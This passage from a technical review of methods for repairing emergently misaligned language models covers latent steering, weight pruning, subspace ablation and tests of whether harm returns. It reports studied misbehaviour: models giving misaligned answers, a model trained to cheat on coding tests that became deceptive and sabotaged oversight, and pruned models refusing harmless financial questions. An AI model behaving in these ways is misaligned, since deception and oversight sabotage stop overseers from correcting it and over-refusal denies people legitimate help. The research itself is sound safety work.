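Steering with almost any vector disturbs a model, and random changes to the weights were enough to lower harmful scores in the Panacea experiments. As a control, Vetter and colleagues therefore sampled 50 random latents per model from the 200 that had risen most and steered well-behaved models towards them. They report results for three of the four models. At the best coherent strength, random latents produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen. The hand-picked latents averaged 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28%, respectively.

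This is good evidence that the chosen latents can cause misalignment. It doesn't show that steering against them suppresses misalignment better than steering against random ones, because the test only covered causing misalignment. Disrupting a behaviour that fine-tuning has just added may not require the rather specific push needed to cause misalignment in a well-behaved model.

The choice of latent clearly matters, although the table shows this only indirectly, without a proper control. If any change of this size could repair a model, steering against different latents in the same model should work about equally well. In Gemma 2, steering against the latent for megalomaniacal declarations almost eliminated misalignment, but steering against the one for gender morality left more than half of it in the legal and security models. Steering against a third latent, for luring and entrapment, left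 the medical model's misalignment at 28.3%, slightly higher than before steering.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing include the typical range for random latents in their charts, for both suppression and induction. A stricter control would use random latents that are active as often and as strongly as the chosen ones. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports such a test for a different behaviour, Llama-3.3-70B correcting itself partway through an answer. Ablating 26 latents linked to self-correction lowered its rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating matched random latents raised it slightly, to 4.2%.

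### Why a latent that causes misalignment may not cure it

In Gemma 3, turning up the harmful jailbreak persona latent could make 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, far more than any fine-tuning did. But turning it down still left 16.3% of the legal model's answers misaligned. Turning up the AI colonization latent made only 4.4% of answers misaligned, but turning it down reduced misalignment more in the legal and medical models. The two Gemma 2 latents in the table caused almost the same amount of misalignment when turned up, but one suppressed it much more than the other when turned down.

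A latent can cause misalignment if steering with it strongly enough makes a model give bad answers. Turning it down can repair a particular model only if it also contributes to that model's misbehavior. Vetter and colleagues suggest that repair works best when the mechanism the latent acts through matches the one behind the misbehavior. Someone repairing a model should therefore test candidate latents on that model rather than rely on how well they misalign a normal one.

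Misalignment was harder to remove from the Llama and Qwen models trained on security data, where 8.3% and 11.7% of answers remained misaligned even with the best latent in the table. Vetter and colleagues describe security as the field that remains challenging, but in Gemma 2, one latent brought the security model below 1%, and in Gemma 3, legal advice left slightly more misalignment than security did. The security models other than Gemma 3 also began with 15% to 18% incoherent answers, which left little room to steer harder without making more answers incoherent.

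Different latents also control different misbehaviours. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but not give more false answers. Steering it with the satire latent, number 31, did produce false answers. Gemma 2, steered with each of its three strongest latents, answered the same prompts with dreams of universal worship, strict rules about gender, or calls for collective action, depending on the latent.

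This mixture depends on the training data. Wang and colleagues found that training on obviously bad advice made sarcasm latents more active, while training on subtly bad advice did more to activate a latent for playing down the importance of things. None of their fine-tuned models behaved exactly like GPT-4o steered with any single latent. Turning down one latent may therefore remove villainous speeches but leave false medical claims, and an average misalignment score might not show which behavior remains.

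### What a fixed dictionary can miss

An SAE trained before the harmful fine-tuning can represent the fine-tuned model's activations only with features it learned from the original model. If fine-tuning creates a feature with its own direction, the SAE may spread it over several unrelated latents or leave it in the reconstruction error. The features an SAE learns also depend on its training text. In a preliminary comparison by Arditi and Chen, an SAE trained only on pre-training data yielded substantially fewer latents related to misalignment than SAEs trained with chat data.

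A crosscoder is an SAE trained on both models together. Each latent has one value but a separate direction for each model, so a large difference between the two directions suggests a change made by fine-tuning. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning because these are small and rare and contribute little to the reconstruction error that training minimises.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a loss for the change itself:

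L = ‖Δ − (W_ft − W_base)z‖²

Δ is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original's, and the two matrices hold the latents' directions in each model. The method reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and can use only the remaining latents to explain Δ. It found latents that changed the relevant behaviour in all ten organisms tested, while other crosscoders did so in at most six. It found no meaningful difference between two identical copies of Llama.

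In the emergently misaligned Llama and Qwen model organisms, steering towards the main latent could also make the original models misaligned. The method used can pick up new features, but the main one it found was something the original models could already express. This suggests that a fixed SAE does not miss the main cause of misalignment in small, narrowly trained model organisms. Steering against the latent suppressed misalignment less strongly than steering towards it induced misalignment. Steering against a second latent, which controlled refusals, made the models comply with harmful requests.

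To find where the persona latents come from, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the latents. The top documents often concerned villains, domination or abuse. Training Gemma 3 on questions and answers that an AI model wrote from such documents produced misalignment rates of up to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% when the source documents were random. Training on the original human-written documents mainly made the models incoherent. These results fit the idea that the personas come from pre-training, but the models' pre-training data are not public, so the ranking shows only what kind of text may have shaped the personas.

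Longer or broader training could still create features that a fixed SAE lacks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that brief fine-tuning made their comparison easy in this respect, because it leaves most of a model's internal representations unchanged.

### Knowing what to look for

Finding these repairs also required knowing what was wrong with the model. Wang and colleagues needed prompts that bring out misalignment to rank the latents, and a judge that recognises misalignment to select among them. Attribution requires examples of bad and good answers.

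They also tried ranking latents without the prompts, using 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm latents ranked between 45th and 73rd, so someone reading descriptions of the top 100 would probably notice them. Two of the final ten latents fell outside the top 1,000. If nobody has thought to test for a problem, this ranking still doesn't show which latents cause it.

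The toxic persona latent can at least serve as a warning. It became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, even though the models still scored 0% for misalignment. It was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, which also scored 0% but was more deceptive in other tests.

However, repairing that model would require different latents. A latent for deception was among the strongest for false claims about using tools the model did not have, and a latent for descriptions of crimes was the strongest for sabotaging oversight. Steering towards the toxic persona increased the sabotage but not the false claims.

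Turning down the toxic-persona latent is unlikely to help with some misaligned answers, because they barely involve it. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on ordinary human-written data, including harmless code, sometimes made it both incoherent and mildly misaligned while the latent was only weakly active. One such model suggested a reckless way of dealing with neighbours on the lawn.

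## How precisely the harm is localized

All these repairs assume that the harm sits in an identifiable part of the model, whether that is a set of weights, a few attention heads, a direction or ten latents. The argument for this usually has three premises:

1. Cutting the chosen part reduces the harmful behaviour.
2. Cutting comparable parts reduces it much less, or not at all.
3. The model's other abilities survive the cut.

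Good evidence for all three makes a repair useful, but it doesn't prove that the chosen part is specialised for harm. Jonas and Kording demonstrated a similar problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the processor of an early Atari console and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time to see whether three video games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game, but this didn't prove that those transistors were specialised for that game.

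By the argument above, a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong would be specific to Donkey Kong. In fact, these transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and a fourth game might have needed them too. Pruning a language model has the same problem, with benchmarks in place of the other games. A weight may serve a general purpose that harmful answers require but the chosen benchmarks don't.

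### Necessary and sufficient parts

A part of a model is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour stops without that part, and sufficient if adding the part to a model that lacks the behaviour produces it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates the difference with a toy circuit that completes the phrase "Nobel Peace Prize". Disrupting the word vectors, an attention head or a later neuron stops the correct answer, so all three are necessary. Restoring only the neuron's output brings the answer back, but restoring only the head's output does not.

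Pruning, ablation and head replacement test whether a component is necessary for the harmful behavior. Transplanting a direction, or steering a well-behaved model towards a latent, tests whether it is sufficient. The two kinds of test can give very different results. In Gemma 3, for example, adding the jailbreak persona could cause far more misalignment than suppressing it removed.

Removing a part that is necessary for the harm stops it, even if that part could not cause the harm by itself. But redundancy can hide the parts that matter. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever some internal score is above zero. The score starts at −1, and two components each add 2, for a total of 3. Removing either component leaves a score of 1, so neither is necessary for the harmful answer, and a search that removes one part at a time would miss both. Yet either is sufficient, because adding it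 to a model with neither raises the score from −1 to 1. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that components can be sufficient without being necessary in an idealised residual stream, even if no later layer compensates for the damage.

Necessity also depends on the test conditions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusals as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If changing some activations makes a model refuse more often, the experiment shows that the change works on the tested prompts, but not that those activations are the only mechanism for refusal or that the change will work on new jailbreaks. They also checked 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supports.

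### Scoring weights by whether they help or hinder

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the argument on individual weights in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. Their main models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, none of which had undergone harmful fine-tuning. The study targeted the ability that safe models still have to write harmful answers once a jailbreak has got past their refusals.

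Their method, B-TAP, starts with 412 harmful requests and the answers that a jailbroken copy of the model gave to them. The loss L is −log p(answer | request), so it is low when the answer is probable. Each weight w gets the score

I = average over examples of w · ∂L/∂w

Setting w to zero changes it by −w, which changes the loss by approximately −w · ∂L/∂w, or −I. A negative score therefore means that deleting the weight raises the loss and makes the harmful answer less probable, so the weight supports harmful answers. B-TAP does not prune weights with positive scores, because they make harmful answers less probable.

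Orgad and colleagues also score each weight on 412 ordinary instructions. Here they ignore the sign, because they want to protect every weight with a large effect on benign answers. They then cut the set

S = (top fraction q for supporting harmful answers) minus (top fraction p for benign answers)

In the following example with four weights, B-TAP selects the two that most support harmful answers and protects the one that matters most for benign answers.

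| Weight | Value | Gradient on harmful answers | Signed harmful score | Unsigned benign score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.20 | 0.01 | Cut |
| B | 0.8 | −0.3 | −0.24 | 0.40 | Protected |
| C | −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.15 | 0.03 | Left alone |
| D | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.02 | 0.06 | Left alone |

Weights A and B support harmful answers the most, but B matters even more for benign ones, so B-TAP prunes only A. This raises the loss by about 0.2 and makes a harmful answer about 18% less likely. An unsigned score would rank C close behind A, even though deleting C would make harmful answers more likely. Antidote uses neither the sign nor a list of protected weights.

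The score is a linear estimate of each weight's effect on the loss, with all other weights held fixed. If two weights can compensate for each other, the loss may hardly depend on either one alone, and both could score close to zero. B-TAP can therefore find a set of weights that matters but miss others that could serve the same function.

### What cutting one weight in 100,000 does

Pruning about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers. Antidote's default mask ratio is at least 20,000 times as high.

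The size of the cut also indicates how much the two lists overlap. For Llama, the list of weights that most supported harmful answers covered 0.004% of weights (q), and the list of weights to protect covered 0.07% (p). If the final cut was 0.001% or less, then at least three quarters of the weights on the first list were also on the second. Most of the weights that support harmful answers in this model therefore seem to support ordinary behavior too, and B-TAP cuts only the rest.

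An automatic classifier scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, with high scores only for answers that comply and give specific, relevant information. The table shows the results of the hardest test, which disabled the model's refusals and added a second jailbreak. The familiar requests come from the same dataset as the 412 examples used to find the weights, but don't include those examples. The new requests come from another dataset.

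| Model | Familiar requests, before | Familiar requests, after | New requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

On familiar requests, the cut removed 82% to 95% of the harmfulness and lowered accuracy on factual questions by at most 5 points. It was less effective on new requests, where Llama's harmfulness score fell by about half, from 0.67. The 32B model's score fell by less than a third, assuming it started at about the same level as on familiar requests. Part of the gap may arise because Orgad and colleagues chose the settings using the familiar requests. In separate tests with five other kinds of jailbreak, harmfulness fell by 32% to 99.5%, depending on the jailbreak and the model.

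The pruned models usually went back to refusing harmful requests. When they couldn't refuse, they often wrote repetitive or incoherent text. The loss of coherence was mainly limited to harmful requests. In the 14B model, coherence fell from 0.96 to 0.75 on those requests but only from 0.94 to 0.93 on trivia questions.

The same weights also seem to contribute to many kinds of harm. Orgad and colleagues located weights using one category of harmful request, such as malware, then pruned them and tested the model on another, such as hate speech, leaving out requests that belonged to both. Harmful answers fell substantially for almost every pair of categories. The sets of weights found for different harms also overlapped much more with one another than with a set found using trivia questions. The method itself accounts for part of this difference, because B-TAP has already excluded the weights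 that matter most for ordinary instructions.

### How specific are these weights?

As a first control, Orgad and colleagues pruned random weights, matching the targeted pruning in the number of weights cut from each matrix and in their absolute values. This changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. The number and size of the deleted weights therefore can't explain the result, though random pruning is an easy control to beat.

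A stricter control pruned the next weights in the ranking instead of the chosen ones. This also reduced harmful answers, but consistently less, and the gap was larger in the Qwen models than in Llama. In Llama, pruning these lower-ranked weights also damaged instruction following more. The ranking is therefore informative, but the weights' contribution to harmful answers declines gradually, with no sharp cutoff at the boundary of the chosen set.

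Orgad and colleagues also tested whether B-TAP would make any ability look separable. When they used it to find and prune the weights behind correct answers to trivia questions, factual accuracy and the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. This is probably because harmful answers also need facts, and the classifier scores vague answers low. The control shows that B-TAP doesn't make every ability look separable, but it covers only one alternative ability, and a very broad one. A narrower skill, such as writing recipes or legal letters, would be a closer match for writing harmful answers.

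The weights behind refusals are close together. Cutting only those within five to seven consecutive layers, 11% to 16% of each model's layers, removed refusals as effectively as cutting all of them. For harmful answers, the range had to cover 16 of Llama's 32 layers, and in the Qwen models no range covering half the layers or less was enough. The critical weights for harmful answers are therefore few but scattered, and a repair that edits a few neighbouring layers would miss many of them.

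### Alignment training makes the weights easier to separate

How well B-TAP could separate harmful answers from other abilities depended heavily on the model's earlier training. Orgad and colleagues measured how far harmfulness could fall for a given loss of factual accuracy. In a test with one jailbreak and a loss of up to 5 points, harmfulness fell by 92% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but by only 48% in the version without alignment training.

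Checkpoints from successive stages of training OLMo-3-7B, an open model, show when the change happens. With a loss of up to 10 points allowed, the reduction in the hardest test was 39% after training on example answers and 94% after the next stage, which trained the model to prefer better answers to worse ones. The reduction was only 40% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which follows instructions but had no explicit safety training. Model size also seems to matter. In the Qwen2.5 family, B-TAP could not separate the two abilities at 1.5 billion parameters. It separated them with a significant loss at 7 billion and worked well at 14 and 32 billion.

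These models differ in more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't show that safety training is the cause. If it is, that would help explain why Antidote did barely better with harmful data than with benign data. Its test model had only modest safety training, so the weights behind harmful behavior may not have been very distinct from the rest.

It is also unclear what happens to these weights when someone fine-tunes an aligned model to be harmful. The training might disable refusals and leave the weights in place, in which case pruning them afterwards should still help. It might also spread the ability to other weights. Fine-tuning a pruned model on 30 harmful examples largely restored its harmful answers, so the ability does not permanently depend on those exact weights.

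### Refusing to talk about money

The benchmarks seem to support the premise that other abilities survive. Pruning the weights for harmful answers lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14B Qwen model. Average accuracy on a set of reasoning tests fell by 4 to 5 points in both.

Orgad and colleagues chose harmless questions about money because models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, so an edit aimed at harmful answers might also affect legitimate advice. The table gives percentages of answers.

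| Model | Refused, before | Refused, after | Apologised, before | Apologised, after | Answered at length, before | Answered at length, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 70.1 | 0 | 0 | 86.4 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 73.0 | 98.7 | 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 45.9 | 98.8 | 89.7 |

The Qwen models mostly apologised and then answered anyway, but Llama became nearly useless for this purpose. Some of the deleted weights evidently suppress refusals, so removing them makes the model refuse too much. The added refusals can't be the whole effect, because there were also fewer harmful answers in the tests that disabled refusals.

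The pruned models also almost always refused to explain why a request was harmful. Llama refused every time, up from half the time, and the 14B Qwen model refused 99% of the time, up from 1%. When a jailbreak got past these refusals, the explanations were still fairly good, though their quality on a five-point scale fell from 4.6 to 4.2 in Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 in Qwen. Llama also wrongly labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models produce harmful content and understand it in largely separate ways. The experiments support this for the underlying ability, but an ordinary user who asked a pruned model about harm would mostly get a refusal.

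### Weights cut before emergent misalignment appears

Orgad and colleagues also applied B-TAP to emergent misalignment, using the medical, financial and sports advice datasets. For each subject, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples, had it answer 1,000 further prompts, and used the answers to score the weights. They then pruned the selected weights from the original model and fine-tuned it on the harmful advice.

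The pruned models became misaligned less often than unpruned ones in every case. Only answers outside the subject of the training data counted as misaligned, so bad financial advice from the finance model did not. The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice about as well as they did without pruning. Pruning weights found with one subject usually also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another. Pruning random weights of similar size had no such effect.

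Because the weights were pruned before the harmful training, this result is evidence that pruning can prevent broad misalignment, not that it can repair a misaligned model. Drake and Eberstadt similarly ablated a direction during training on insecure code, rather than afterward. The result shows that narrow training leads to broad misalignment partly through these weights. A model that is already misaligned may carry the harm in changes to many other weights, and pruning the same small set might then do little. Pruning the misaligned model itself would settle whether it helps.

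The weights behind harmful answers are mostly not the ones behind emergent misalignment. Pruning the harmful-answer weights before fine-tuning reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. The abstract of an earlier version of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* stated that the compactness of these weights explains emergent misalignment. The later abstract drops this explanation and treats harmful answers and emergent misalignment as distinct failures, which fits the results better. It also agrees with Betley and colleagues' finding that models can have either fault without the other.

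Models trained on the three advice datasets do seem to rely on some of the same components. Besides the overlap in weights, the three attention heads that Haseeb and Tahir found in all their organisms were partly interchangeable between organisms. Putting one organism's head outputs into another recovered 59% to 119% of the heads' usual effect on the second organism's preference for fixed misaligned answers.

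### Good advice in the wrong place

The three datasets may resemble one another more than real cases of harmful fine-tuning do, since each consists of plainly bad advice. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) reports misalignment produced by answers that were appropriate in their original context. Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained on sets of 1,000 such examples. The answers in one set recommended choosing animals by sex for breeding, and the test questions were about how to treat men and women. Those in another encouraged researchers to keep and share data, and the test was about the private data of app users. Those in the third described real dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs, and the test was about human safety.

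The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51% on the gender questions, and from at most 2.4% to 12–31% on privacy. Physical safety changed less in the Llama models, which already did badly on it. On the usual questions for emergent misalignment, no model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time, so a defender who relied on those questions would have found nothing to repair.

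Bakman and colleagues then computed a direction for each subject from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. Steering the original models along it made them misaligned more often than steering along a random direction. But the directions for different subjects were nearly at right angles, so there was no common direction to remove. Earlier work on emergent misalignment, by contrast, had found cosine similarities above 0.8. Ten latents chosen because they represent villains and sarcasm would probably not help much either.

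The comparison with the earlier work isn't entirely even, because Bakman and colleagues took each direction from answers about a different subject, which may by itself make the directions less similar. Their steering test shows only that the directions can cause misalignment. They did not ablate the directions in the fine-tuned models, so it is unclear whether the harm depends on them.

Even if ablation worked, it might remove something useful. The training and test questions had very similar activations before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning shifted both in similar ways. Bakman and colleagues argue that the model learns one behaviour, such as recommending that data be kept, and uses it in both contexts. If so, the privacy violation and the good advice to researchers share a direction. The model's mistake is using the behaviour in the wrong context, and ablation can't correct that because it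 treats both contexts alike.

This overlap was likely because they wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions. Rewording the questions reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it. A milder version also appeared after training on 391 ordinary examples of picking the best of several options, taken from the public instruction dataset Dolly. This training made the models more willing to choose between groups of people than training on random Dolly examples did.

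The remedy, like the direction, was specific to the subject. In the privacy test, adding 50 good answers about user data to the training set brought misalignment back to its original level, but adding 4,000 general safety examples did not.

### Directions that carry both skill and harm

Some repairs, such as Safe LoRA, assume that safety occupies a small set of directions in the weights, called a safety subspace. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

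They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of this change. If the columns of U are the k most important directions, then

Δ′ = (I − UUᵀ)Δ

removes everything in the fine-tuning change Δ that lies along them. This is the same projection as in direction ablation, applied to a weight change instead of an activation. They fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, and removed more and more of these directions.

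Harmfulness and mathematical skill fell together. Removing the alignment directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate to removing random directions, but damaged mathematics more. Conversely, keeping only the part of a change that lay along the alignment directions preserved more mathematical skill after mathematics training, and more harmfulness after harmful training, than keeping random directions did. Any change along the alignment directions therefore seems to have a large effect on the model, whether or not that effect is harmful.

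Ponkshe and colleagues also considered whether the safety subspace might lie elsewhere. If it existed, harmful training and alignment training should change the same directions, since one weakens safety and the other strengthens it. Instead, the changes from harmful training overlapped most with those from mathematics training. Activations did not separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones any more clearly, as two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with ordinary mathematics prompts.

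These results and those of Orgad and colleagues can both be true, although they look like opposites. Singular value decomposition finds the directions in which the weights changed most overall, and one weight in 100,000 contributes almost nothing to those directions. B-TAP also excludes weights that matter for benign tasks from pruning, while Ponkshe and colleagues remove whole directions, including any useful changes along them. A fairer comparison would exclude the part of each direction that mathematics training also uses before removing the rest.

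The models also differ, and Ponkshe and colleagues tested models of sizes at which B-TAP struggled too, at least in the Qwen family. Running both methods on the same 14B or 32B model would show whether the disagreement comes from model size or from the difference between single weights and whole directions.

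## Whether the behaviour is gone or only suppressed

A repaired model can pass every safety test and still be easy to make harmful again. The company hosting it may fine-tune it on another customer's data, and users may send prompts the testers never tried. If the harmful behaviour comes back quickly under such conditions, the repair only suppressed it.

To check whether the behaviour is gone or only suppressed, researchers can train the repaired model on a small amount of additional harmful data, add the harmful direction back into its activations, or try unusual prompts such as jailbreaks and requests in other languages. They then measure how much training, added direction or prompting it takes to bring the behaviour back.

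Even a safe model that was never harmfully fine-tuned would fail these tests. Qi and colleagues needed only ten harmful examples to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A repaired model should therefore be compared with the model as it was before the harmful fine-tuning. The repair has removed the behaviour if the repaired model is as hard to make harmful as the original was, and has only suppressed it if the repaired model is easier to make harmful. Some researchers want the behaviour to be harder to bring out than in the original, but a repair can fall short of that and still have undone everything the harmful fine-tuning did.

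### Blocking a persona subspace during training

Nadaf ran several of these tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, starting with directions taken from the original model. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as reckless and harmful, and once after a prompt describing the writer as cautious and helpful, so the difference in activations should come from the description. Many such pairs gave up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 of the model's 48 layers. The combinations of these directions make up what Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

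Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice and projected the subspace out of the activations at every training step. The projection was off during testing, so the results reflect what the weights had learned. The model trained without the projection gave misaligned answers to 27.7% of questions on other subjects, while the model trained with it gave none in 2,100 answers. Projecting out a random subspace of the same rank left the rate at 27.5%, but this is a weak control, as it is in direction ablation. A second pass through the data barely changed the result, with 0.02% of answers misaligned with the projection and 25.3% without it.

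The projection also stopped the model from learning the task. The share of finance answers that gave the reckless advice in the training data fell from 90% to zero. The experiment therefore didn't separate broad misalignment from this narrower behaviour, which is also harmful. Nadaf can't tell whether the projection removed something specific to misalignment or the model's ability to play any bad character. Nadaf also used the same judge score for both outcomes, so anything that made all answers more aligned would have lowered both. The answers stayed fluent, but Nadaf didn't test this model's general ability.

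Other training-time methods have done better on this point. Drake and Eberstadt's ablation, for example, left the skill of writing insecure code nearly intact. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) also projects directions out during training, but it finds them by comparing the original model with a misaligned version. A person then picks the relevant ones. According to Nadaf, the method reduced misalignment by up to about a factor of ten. Without the human selection, it also removed misalignment but destroyed performance on the intended task. Adding 100 harmless examples to the training data worked equally well, so the method is mainly useful when the data can't be changed.

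### The same subspace in a finished model

A repair has to work on a model that is already misaligned. When Nadaf projected the same subspace out of a trained model organism during generation, misalignment fell only from 27.9% to 17.7%, a relative reduction of 36% (95% interval 16.6% to 51.9%). Projecting out a random subspace left the rate at 28.2%.

Nadaf's two possible explanations are that the finished model also produces misaligned answers through other routes, or that projection is a weaker operation at this stage. The choice of layers could also explain part of the gap, since Nadaf intervened at only three, while Soligo and colleagues removed far more by ablating at every layer. The 36% result therefore applies to this subspace at these three layers, not to ablation in general.

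Nadaf misaligned the original model by adding the subspace's leading direction to its activations, measuring the dose as a fraction of an activation's typical length. At doses of 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, the share of misaligned answers was 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. At least 98% of answers stayed coherent, and a random vector of the same length produced no misalignment. At a dose of 0.5, fewer than 5% of answers were coherent.

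The original model had never been through harmful fine-tuning, yet a large enough injection made it more misaligned than the fine-tuned model. Even a perfect rollback would leave a model that responds to injection in this way, so the response does not by itself show that the behaviour was only suppressed.

### Three edits to the weights

Nadaf also tried to write the repair into the weights with three edits, none of which worked. Nadaf presents this as evidence against repairing models by editing weights after training, but only one of the edits was made to a misaligned model.

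The edits were scored by a margin instead of by judging new answers. For each prompt, the margin is

log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

where both answers are fixed in advance. It is measured in nats, and a rise of one nat makes the misaligned answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the aligned one. In the original model the average was about −79, so the aligned answers were far more likely.

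| Edit | Model edited | What it removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating a direction | Original | One direction per layer, from six matrices | Margin fell by 0.23; margin for writing bad characters fell by 0.46 |
| Subtracting from the update | Three misaligned organisms | Persona subspace, from the LoRA addition | Margin fell by 0.03 to 0.15, after rising by about 30 in fine-tuning |
| Clearing the subspace | Original | Persona subspace, from six matrices | Same injected dose raised the margin again |

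The isolating edit was meant to test whether a tendency to be misaligned can be separated from the ability to write villains, which a novelist might want to keep. Nadaf computed a direction for each, projected the villain-writing direction out of the misalignment direction, and removed what remained from the weights. If the two were separable, the margin for misaligned answers should have fallen much more than the margin for writing villains. It fell less, although the difference was within the margin of error. Both changes were tiny, and the original model gave no misaligned answers, so the edit had little to remove.

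The subtraction is the closest of the three to a real repair. Nadaf took the weight change that had misaligned each organism and subtracted the part that lay in the persona subspace, about 0.3% of the total. If that share refers to squared size, it is barely more than the 0.23% that twelve random directions would contain. The edit therefore removed very little, and it reversed at most 0.5% of the rise in the margin. In two of the three organisms, the margin for the narrow task fell further than the margin for broad misalignment.

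For the clearing edit, Nadaf removed the subspace from the output matrices of layers 18, 24 and 30 in the original model, then injected the direction again. The margin rose by at least 4 nats at a dose of 0.15 both with and without the edit, and it rose about 21% faster with the dose in the edited model. Injecting a random direction had hardly any effect. If the edit had removed the behaviour, bringing it back should have taken a larger dose.

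Nadaf also repeated the original procedure for finding the persona directions on the edited model. About 97% of what it found lay inside the subspace that the edit had cleared. No training followed the edit, so nothing had grown back, although Nadaf describes the direction as having re-formed. The edit changed only six of the 96 matrices that write to the residual stream (two in each of the 48 layers). The other 90 could still write along the same directions, and Nadaf did not test an edit that covered all 96.

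There was also little reason to expect the edited model to need a larger injected dose before it misbehaved. Injection adds the direction after the edited matrices have acted, and nearly all the later weights that respond to it are unchanged. The dose of 0.15 is also a lenient threshold for misbehaviour, since the original model was misaligned only 0.3% of the time at that dose in the earlier test with judged answers. The clearing edit clearly failed to make the model resistant to injection, but this doesn't show whether a similar edit could repair a misaligned model.

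### Directions a model reads and directions its weights write

According to Nadaf, the edits failed because the directions that fine-tuning writes are different from the ones that affect a model's answers. They can differ because later layers can turn one direction into another.

A residual stream might have two coordinates, with the answer becoming harmful if the second one is large. Fine-tuning changes an early layer so that it adds (2, 0). A later, unchanged layer adds 1.5 times the first coordinate to the second, which gives (2, 3). The harm depends on the direction (0, 1), but projecting that direction out of the changed layer's weights does nothing, because the layer writes only along (1, 0). Projecting (0, 1) out of the activations after the later layer removes the harm, and so does projecting (1, 0) out of the changed layer's weights.

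Soligo and colleagues had found the same pattern in their model organism, whose LoRA addition added almost nothing along the misalignment direction. Nadaf's training experiments also support this finding. In a separate run that trained only the output matrices, Nadaf blocked all weight changes along the persona subspace. Misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block, and the model learned the reckless financial advice about as well. Projecting the same subspace out of the activations, by contrast, had prevented misalignment. Weight changes along the subspace can still produce some misalignment, since the rate reached 11.5% when Nadaf allowed only those changes.

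The directions that fine-tuning does write are a more promising target for a weight edit. Nadaf computed eight such directions from the weight changes of three misaligned model organisms. In a new fine-tuning run, these directions contained 17% of the squared weight change, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. Nadaf blocked them during training but never removed them from a finished model.

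The training result is only modestly encouraging. Blocking these directions lowered the margin by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for random directions. The judged misalignment rate fell from 22.6% to 20.9%, which is within sampling noise for 700 answers per model. The margin for writing bad characters on request also fell, from 9.3 to 3.5, so the block may mostly have made villainous text of any kind less likely.

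Nadaf also proposes computing, for each prompt, which weight changes would most increase the activation along the persona direction. This would take one backward pass and account for the layers in between, but Nadaf did not try it.

All three edits therefore used the same persona directions, copied unchanged from the activations to the weights, so their agreement is closer to one negative result than to three. The experiments also come from one independent researcher working on one model with LoRA, and nobody else appears to have repeated the edits. Nadaf discloses that recomputing 24 headline results from the raw data reproduced all of them, but that more than half of the 3,829 entries in the paper's record have never been recomputed.

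### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

A repair can also remove a behaviour from ordinary answers but leave it to return in a particular context. Nadaf cites Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until such a context triggers it. Testing the model with the usual eight questions would not detect this.

Nadaf's evidence on this point is unclear. After the clearing edit, a prompt that made bad behaviour seem expected raised the margin for misaligned answers. The rise crossed the 4-nat threshold according to the main text, but not according to the appendix. Nadaf also reports no result for the unedited model with the same prompt, so the rise may have nothing to do with the edit.

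Repairs for lost refusals are clearer examples. SLDR failed on requests in Zulu, and the repair by Orgad and colleagues worked unevenly across jailbreaks. Both would have looked better if tested only on plain requests.

### Relearning from 30 examples

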